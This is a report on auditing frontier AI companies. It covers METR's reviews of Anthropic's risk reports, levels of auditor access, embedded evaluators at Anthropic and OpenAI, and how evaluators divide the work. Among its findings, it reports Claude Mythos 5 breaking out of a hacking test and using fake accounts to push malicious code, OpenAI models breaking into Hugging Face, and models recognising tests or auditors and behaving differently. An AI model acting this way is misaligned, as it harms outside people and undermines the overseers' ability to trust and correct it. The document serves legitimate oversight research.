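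Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028, so the best public examples are voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. One of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), concerned misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

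### Compliance and safety

The Illinois audits will establish whether a developer followed its own safety framework, while METR mostly reviews whether the risk is low. A developer can follow its framework even though the risk is high, or break it even though the risk is low.

For example, the supplier of Tern's underlying model promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 on its biological weapons test. If staff test the latest model on time and it scores 58, the company has complied, but the risk is still high if a model that scores 50 can already guide an amateur through the hardest steps. If staff forget to test a tiny model that can't answer school chemistry questions, the company has broken its promise, though the model is almost harmless.

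Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for models that can automate AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than its safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR did not conclude that Anthropic had broken its policy. But when a framework attaches duties to a threshold, a compliance auditor has to determine whether a model has crossed it, even if the risk is low.

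Auditors also need different evidence to judge compliance and safety. They can often settle whether a developer complied from good records of what its staff did. Safety depends partly on what a model might do in situations that have not arisen yet, so even an auditor with every record will be less certain about it.

### Agreeing on scope and criteria

The scope sets out which models, risks, dates and parts of the company the auditor will examine. A narrow scope saves time but can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole from one part. For example, a developer may protect its public service well but leave the files that make up the trained model exposed on an internal server. Anyone who stole those files could run the model without its safeguards. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help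 when other software breaks the task into a long series of steps. The auditor may also have tested a version with stricter settings than customers get.

The developer's framework supplies most of the criteria for a compliance audit, but criteria for safety are harder to find. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to discuss "auditing" because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria rather than only validate the company's choices. Otherwise a developer could choose the tests on which its model does best.

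The parties also have to agree on who may publish what. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's misalignment review altogether, although later contracts give evaluators more freedom. A sensible agreement also covers what happens if a developer withholds evidence. If the developer has no good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already can.

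### What each kind of access allows

Early outside tests of AI models mostly relied on "black-box" access, in which testers send a model prompts and read its answers but can't see how it produced them. In 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argued that a rigorous audit requires more than this. Auditors who can inspect and modify a model can attack it more effectively and look for the causes of its behaviour. The paper also called for developers to share information that auditors can't get from the model itself, such as how it was trained and what the developer's own tests found.

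| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the product as a customer would | Whether ordinary users can trigger certain failures | What the model would do without its safeguards; how the company works |
| Model without safeguards | Test the model with its filters off | How much harm could follow if the safeguards failed | Abilities that better prompts or more training would bring out |
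| Weights and internals | Retrain the model and study its internal activity | Whether there are signs that it hides abilities or recognises tests | Activity that current methods can't interpret |
| Documents and logs | Compare promises with decisions and incidents | Whether staff followed procedures in the cases examined | Events that nobody recorded; files the company withheld |
| People | Ask how and why staff made decisions | How the company works in practice | What staff don't know or won't admit |

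A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Auditors who fine-tune a copy can find out whether a little extra training restores a dangerous ability that the developer tried to suppress, which they can't learn by testing the model through its public interface.

Testing a model without safeguards can reveal harmful behaviour. In one such test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*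 (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Nine in 43 is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how often customers would see such behaviour, because they have different tasks and Anthropic's generally released models carry cyber safeguards. The test does show that the company can't rely on the model's own restraint if those safeguards fail.

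Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access above all to a company's staff. He told Krywko, for the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none.

Interviews can lead an auditor to problems that the records alone might not suggest. Suppose a release checklist has every box ticked, but the engineer who signed it explains that she received it ten minutes before the launch and had no authority to delay. The auditor could then ask for the time stamps on earlier checklists to find out whether this happens often. Staff may misremember or protect colleagues, so the auditor should still check their accounts against the records.

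Brundage and colleagues suggest preventing leaks by having auditors work on company premises or monitored laptops, and by showing some of them only part of the material. They also want test environments that the developer can't observe. A developer that learned an auditor's questions could train its next model to answer them, so a good score would mean little. Anthropic and AISI have tested a system for keeping both sides' information confidential, but only on small models outside normal service.

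### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine these kinds of access. The costs below are their estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What it can detect | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface; some documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out |
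| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; a choice of only the favourable test results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
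| AAL-4 | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on what the company tells it, so it can catch mistakes but not lies. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself and checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. It still assumes that the samples it examines are representative and that nobody is deceiving it.

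To drop that assumption, an auditor must be able to detect things the company never mentioned. One method is to account for the company's computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter but its records show only 80, the other 20 may reflect idle time, poor bookkeeping or an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues consider such accounting technically hard, which is one reason they expected AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest.

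METR's misalignment review doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because Jurkovic and colleagues had confidential information that many AAL-1 auditors would lack but did not do the model testing that even AAL-1 calls for. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report, which included material the public did not see, and called their review "relatively lightweight".

### Reading the records

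An auditor often starts with the developer's own argument that its models are safe enough. The auditor then identifies the claims that the conclusion depends on and asks for the evidence behind them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). The evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) included internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

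Logs can reveal events that managers don't know about. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

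Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident because they had to assemble the evidence for an outsider, METR. An auditor should still ask how the wider search could fail. The first scan discarded about 98 per cent of the transcripts, so a break-in that left none of the expected signs would never have reached the second scan. The auditor could read a random sample of the discarded transcripts, or plant a few known break-ins and see whether the scan finds them.

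Records can also show that a safeguard was missing from part of the company. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which drew on the company's August risk report. Testing the public product could not have uncovered this, so an auditor would need a list of every way people access the models and evidence that the filters ran on each.

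### Running and repeating tests

After reading a developer's test results, an auditor can repeat some of the tests. Suppose the maker of Tern's model ran its weapons test ten times, got scores from 54 to 66, and reported only the 54. The score is genuine, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model was comfortably below the threshold of 60. An auditor who repeated the test several times, or asked for the log of every run, would probably notice that the model sometimes scores above 60.

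Auditors also design their own tests. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot to examine whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately act against their developers. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) groups the findings by means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether anything would stop them).

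All such tests assume that a model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere, which has become doubtful. Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined after the hacking exercise, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about why. Better training may have made the newer models safer, or those models may have recognised that they were in a test. The test results would be the same either way, but the models would behave very differently in use depending on which explanation is right.

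**Models that recognise the user.** A model often has clues about who is using it. Some programming tools put the user's email address into the text the model reads, and models can identify some authors from their writing style alone. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, studied how models respond to these clues. They kept the tasks the same and changed only the apparent user, trying 280 identities on four tasks with 24 models, according to a summary in High Learning Rate's *Models Notice Who Is Asking* (2026).

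The average effects were small but statistically significant, and varied between models and individuals. When the user seemed to be a recognised AI researcher or to belong to certain AI organisations, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could report less confidence in their own behaviour, reason more often and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The bias can therefore make the developer look worse, since a well-known auditor might find a model more willing to help with something dangerous than a stranger would.

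Small differences in how a model treats recognised auditors matter when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous help to 2 per cent of anonymous users and 1.5 per cent of recognised auditors. A recognised auditor would underestimate the failure rate by a quarter. The auditor would need about 10,800 independent conversations under each identity to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and few would run that many on one type of request.

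The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models' reasoning, although their behaviour still changes. Auditors can hide their email addresses and vary their style, but they can't check whether this worked just by reading the reasoning. Steinhardt said the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

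Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when nothing suggests it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anticipate new problems. Both seem right, but about different failures. A sample of real conversations can show how often a common problem occurs, while a deliberate test can show how a model would handle a situation no customer has yet created. If the model responds differently to the same kind of request in the sample and in the test, the auditor has reason to suspect that it detected that it was being tested.

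### How METR weighed Anthropic's evidence

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. It focused its assessment on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model it did not plan to release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the misalignment argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic also expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment across all situations, and expects little harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations. If a model did misbehave, the company thinks monitoring and other safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe, though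 only "somewhat likely" if the problem is both unknown and pervasive. The remaining claims are that it has considered the right threats and that nobody is likely to have planted misalignment on purpose.

Anthropic based its claim about unknown, pervasive misalignment on experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models badly, the way it had trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. It did not treat any of this evidence as conclusive on its own. Together, the four kinds of evidence make a strong case only if they would fail for different reasons. If a model could fool the tests, its predecessors might have fooled them too, which would weaken the first kind of evidence as well as the last. Anthropic listed among the limitations of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believed.

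Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

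An auditor can agree that a risk is low and still reject much of the developer's argument for that conclusion. For example, an auditor might calculate the risk by multiplying the chance that a model is misaligned, the chance that the safeguards then fail, and the chance that the model can then cause a catastrophe. If one of these chances is low enough, the risk is low even if the developer's arguments about the other two are wrong.

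| | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Able to cause a catastrophe | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate | 1% | 10% | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Auditor's estimate | 20% | 50% | 0.2% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Auditor's estimate for a more capable model | 20% | 50% | 20% | **1 in 50** |

The developer and the auditor agree on the overall risk of the current model, but the auditor's estimate rises a hundredfold once a new model is as capable as the developer assumed. METR's agreement with Anthropic about risk is similarly fragile, because it depends mainly on the limits of models that Anthropic is working to improve.

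METR relied on what Anthropic had written and could not test whether the report left out something important. Readers can reasonably treat the review as an expert's judgement of Anthropic's case, but not as an independent measurement of the models. METR's criticism of the report is more reliable than its agreement with it, because a missing document might show that the risk is higher, while METR needed only the report to find that its evidence was inadequate.

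### Drafts, redactions and publication

Developers normally read an auditor's draft before publication. They can correct factual errors, but they may also press for gentler wording, so readers need to know what changed. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had removed nothing, that they had made minor changes in response to its comments, and that none of their conclusions had changed.

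METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies in the pilot, and the companies then approved which confidential evidence it could publish, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company's managers got a detailed account of their own weaknesses, while the public got a less detailed report covering all four companies.

Redactions had a larger effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it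 could and could not discuss.

That table shows where the gaps are but doesn't fill them. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and outsiders have no way to find out.

### Keeping a conclusion up to date

An auditor's published review may lead the developer to revise its own report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerned an earlier report, from February, in which Anthropic rated the risk as very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. After Anthropic planned changes, METR published an updated review that took them into account, along with the original review and a list of the differences. METR (2026) expected to update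 the review again if Anthropic's final text departed from the plan in ways that affected METR's opinion.

New models can make even a careful audit's conclusions obsolete. METR's misalignment review appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the period it covered had ended, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. A longer investigation would have produced better evidence about the July models, but readers would have learned even less from it about the models they were using.

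Brundage and colleagues propose checking some things more often than others. An auditor might examine a company's decision-making once or twice a year, review each major training run or release as it happens, and use software to check the models' settings daily for changes. Each conclusion would state the model version and safeguards it applies to, and would lapse if either changed. METR (2026) sees more promise in regular assessments of a whole company than in a check before every release. Regular assessments can cover internal models that are never released, but a dangerous model could still appear between assessments.

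Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. One auditor could spend three weeks on interviews and a few hundred test prompts while another spends nine months inside the company with access to the weights, and both could call the result an audit. The AALs would at least give readers a label for the difference, but they are only a proposal, and auditors don't have to follow them.

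Cotra doubts that anyone can write a good standard while much of the evidence stays secret. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. She wants developers to publish more of their evidence about risk so that others can challenge and improve the methods. Some of that evidence could help rivals or criminals, as developers argue. But publishing how a monitoring system performed on a set of planted failures, for instance, would give outsiders something to test without revealing a model or how to train one.

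## How do AI labs, nonprofits, government institutes and audit firms divide the work?

AI companies' own staff produce most of the evidence about frontier models, because they build the models and can test them every day. Nonprofits and research companies check parts of that evidence, and government institutes test some models for dangerous abilities. Accounting, certification and security firms know how to judge whether a company follows written rules, but they have mostly worked on other kinds of systems. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 call for knowledge of both frontier models and compliance auditing.

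Outside evaluators used to test a finished or nearly finished model through an interface. In 2026, a few began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The companies' own teams

A frontier developer's safety staff measure what each new model can do, attack its safeguards, monitor the AI agents their colleagues use, and write the risk reports that outsiders later review. They see more than any other group because they can study a model during training, read internal logs and question the engineers who wrote the code. But the company pays them and decides what they may publish, so readers of a risk report can't tell whether a worried researcher objected to its wording and was overruled.

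The companies also decide how much outsiders do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the think tank GovAI, quotes promises from three developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer could keep any of these promises while commissioning very few outside tests.

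OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside evaluations as a supplement to those the company runs under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Outsiders examined whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and hack computers. Having outsiders repeat some of the company's work is useful because two teams with different methods are less likely to make the same mistake.

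### METR, Apollo Research and Transluce

METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. It relies on donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. METR says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. Governments also fund some of its work. The UK AI Security Institute is a donor, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice.

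Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Developers include its results in the system cards they publish with new models. In July 2026, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. The nonprofit Transluce, which ran the study of models that recognise their users, also builds open tools that other researchers can use to examine AI behaviour.

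These groups long had little access beyond the model itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the last version before release comes too late, because a model can do harm inside the company months earlier. For example, a check on the final version could not have prevented an incident during internal testing in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The risk of such harm depends heavily on whether the company's monitors cover all of the model's uses.

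Evaluators don't necessarily see themselves as auditors. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" and offers METR's tests to government or other auditors. METR has since gained much deeper access, but it still mostly reviews risk rather than compliance.

### Research companies

Goodfire is a private company that studies what happens inside AI models, a field known as interpretability. OpenAI has engaged it to help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of them, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

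Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI controls the work, Goodfire is a first party under ISO's definitions rather than a third party. Goodfire's findings could make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much reason to trust them. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, so Goodfire does seem willing to stay separate from its client.

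### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belong to government departments, so taxpayers pay for their tests. They have an advantage in subjects such as biological weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret, but their access depends largely on what developers agree to share. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that both institutes had helped to test models before release. AISI's hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5 shows that such work can reveal a lot. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, a Transformer newsletter from the spring of 2026, criticises government testing.

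In August 2026 the US government adopted a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Developers that take part let government testers examine a model before the public can use it, which leaves time to strengthen the safeguards. No law requires developers to take part. Testing before release also comes too late to catch harm that a model does inside the company, as in the Hugging Face case.

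A government test of this kind is an evaluation, not an audit. Suppose government testers find that the model behind Tern's refund chatbot scores 63 on a biological weapons test. Officials now know something important about the model, but they don't know that its developer promised extra safeguards above 60, or whether staff added them. To find out, someone would have to compare the company's records with its written promises and report a conclusion. Civil servants could do this too, as public audit offices already do with government agencies, but they would need criteria and a right to see the records.

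### Accounting, certification and security firms

Accountants and certifiers have standards for collecting evidence, rules about conflicts of interest, and a set format for their conclusions, all of which the evaluators lack. The audited company usually pays them. They get access to the documents, logs and staff within the agreed scope and normally report to the client, which may share a SOC 2 report in confidence or display a certificate on its website. Security firms try to break into a client's systems and list the weaknesses they find. Some also test AI models, including Pattern Labs, which OpenAI named among the outsiders that examined its o3 model in 2025.

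Consulting firms have begun to evaluate frontier AI models. Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture, which is better known for advising large companies on technology, and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks.

### Outsiders inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

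Next, in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

**Anthropic and METR.** In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. A team of six from METR started the next month, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides the team's equipment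 and workspace.

METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but no longer has the veto it held over METR's misalignment review. Redactions can still be extensive, as they were in METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the developer they examine and should not depend on it for money or operations.

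Anthropic likens the embedded team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. This is a fair description of the difference in power, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they work for a government that can punish it. METR's main leverage is publicity, which may still be effective against a company that has publicly promised access.

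Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge of employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

The access falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than promised. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger commitment.

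| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | Who gets the results | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and safety practices | The public | Sensitive information, but not the whole report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | The public, in two reports | Confidential information; unconfirmed statements by staff |
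| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | The public | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether the company's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | The public; a board committee gets the full version | Confidential information; **all results on internal-only models** |
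| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December 2026. Transluce's staff can test a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' written reasoning and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything more, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what it got. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

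Transluce has editorial control over its report but may publish results only on released models. If it found serious deception in an internal model and none in the public one, its published report could include only the reassuring result. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, so somebody with authority over the company would know. The restriction is still serious because outsiders have no other way to test unreleased models.

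Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that Apollo is sending six people for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 104 weeks of work, compared with three in METR's first pilot at Anthropic. The Apollo team will look for evidence that training rewarded models for undermining their developers, that models do so in tests or in internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it.

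Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. The agreement calls OpenAI's confirmation an "attestation", a word accountants use for their own signed conclusion. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skipped a test because it was short of time. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it could also make interviews less useful as evidence.

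Payment plays a smaller part in these arrangements than in an ordinary audit. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks. METR takes no fee from either company. Working so closely with a developer could still weaken an evaluator's judgement, even without a fee.

Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms than OpenAI's. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to receive anything else they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. Assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. They acknowledge that this takes up staff time and exposes trade secrets, and suggest standard contracts, supervision and limits on what evaluators can take off site.

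### From a test result to a decision

One group can build on another's work, as happened with OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. OpenAI's staff built the system, and two researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested it for three weeks in the summer of 2026. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several gaps. For example, when the testing began, no monitor covered reinforcement learning runs, the training runs in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

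The evaluators found a gap that might not have broken any written promise. If OpenAI wrote the new practice into its safety framework, an Illinois auditor could list the past year's training runs and check that the monitor was switched on for each. Audits like this would make sure that a lab keeps its promises after public attention has moved on.

The groups also share tools and advice. METR, a small nonprofit, has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and says at least one government unit uses it. METR also has a contract with the European AI Office on methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The office is part of the European Commission, which can fine developers, so METR's methods may eventually influence regulatory decisions.

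Audits have little effect unless somebody acts on the findings. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a named senior employee accountable for responding and to publish which recommendations it will adopt. They want serious or unresolved problems to go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then to a government body if the company still fails to deal with them. Under the procedure Transluce has published, disputes over access and redactions can go no higher than the OpenAI Foundation board's committee. Illinois's Attorney General will be able to sue, but only over a breach of the state's law, so the company would still decide what to do about a dangerous model that breaks no rule.

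### What falls between the groups

Evaluators have no agreed standard for turning their findings into a verdict. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which will help readers judge its independence and access. But AEF-1 covers only those conditions, so two evaluators who met it could still disagree about how much evidence is enough to call a model safe.

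Audit firms, by contrast, can check records but lack expertise in how models behave. An accountant can confirm that staff ran a test on 3 March and recorded a score of 58, but deciding whether the model deliberately did badly takes someone who has studied how models behave in tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

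Some subjects also get little coverage. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so all four outside groups are working on related problems. An Illinois auditor will have to cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models. The four groups' reports will help with some of those subjects but offer little on others, such as whether thieves could copy a model's weights.

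Security is a concern for evaluators too, because a group that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Certification and security firms could help by checking the evaluators' security.

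### One team or separate professions?

A joint team of accountants and AI evaluators would combine skills that each group lacks. Suppose the developer of Tern's underlying model promised to test whether the model could help someone build biological weapons, "using the best available methods", and to add safeguards if it scored above 60. The accountants find a properly dated record of a score of 58 and, on their own, would pass the company. An evaluator on the team notices that the testers used only simple questions, repeats the test with better ones and gets 66. Without the accountants, the evaluator might not have known about the promise.

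Illinois's law points towards joint teams, since it requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting specialists in frontier safety. Financial auditors similarly bring in actuaries to examine insurers. Charnock and colleagues also expect evaluation teams to need members from several organisations as they take on more subjects. A joint team would also spare the developer from explaining its systems twice.

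Ajeya Cotra's argument for more public evidence is the best reason to keep some evaluators separate. Cotra thinks outside investigations should resemble science, with researchers forming hypotheses about risk, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing the evidence so that others can disagree. An evaluator hired for a compliance audit would have to spend most of their time checking the developer's existing promises. If they discovered a danger that the developer's framework didn't mention, the audit report might have no place for it. Public evidence also lets other scientists judge the evaluators and lets rival companies copy safety methods that work. Audit files are normally confidential, which makes both harder.

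Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, an approach borrowed from independent auditing in other industries. Apollo is following this plan at OpenAI, where one of the claims it will examine is that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers. This is close to an accountant's attestation, but it would settle little if developers' claims are as vague as Cotra thinks.

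For the annual audits in Illinois, the argument for the joint team is stronger. The law requires a judgment based on written criteria, and neither profession can make a good one alone. The joint team is less suited to finding risks that nobody has written down yet, so developers and donors would still need to support open-ended investigations by researchers who don't report to the auditor.

| Group | Main work | Who pays | What it can see | What it may publish |
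|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Test and monitor models; write risk reports | The developer | Nearly everything | What the developer approves |
| METR, Apollo Research and Transluce | Test models; review or investigate risks and safeguards | METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies; Transluce takes no fee for its OpenAI pilot | From an interface to employee-like access, depending on the agreement | Their own conclusions, usually after redactions |
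| Research companies such as Goodfire | Study models' internal workings; help to improve training | Clients and investors | What the client needs them to examine | Selected findings |
| Government institutes (AISI and CAISI) | Test models for dangerous abilities | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | Findings that are neither confidential nor dangerous to release |
| Accounting, certification and security firms | Judge controls against criteria; look for security weaknesses | Usually the audited company | Records, staff and systems within the agreed scope | Often only a certificate; Illinois will require a summary and a redacted report |

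## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

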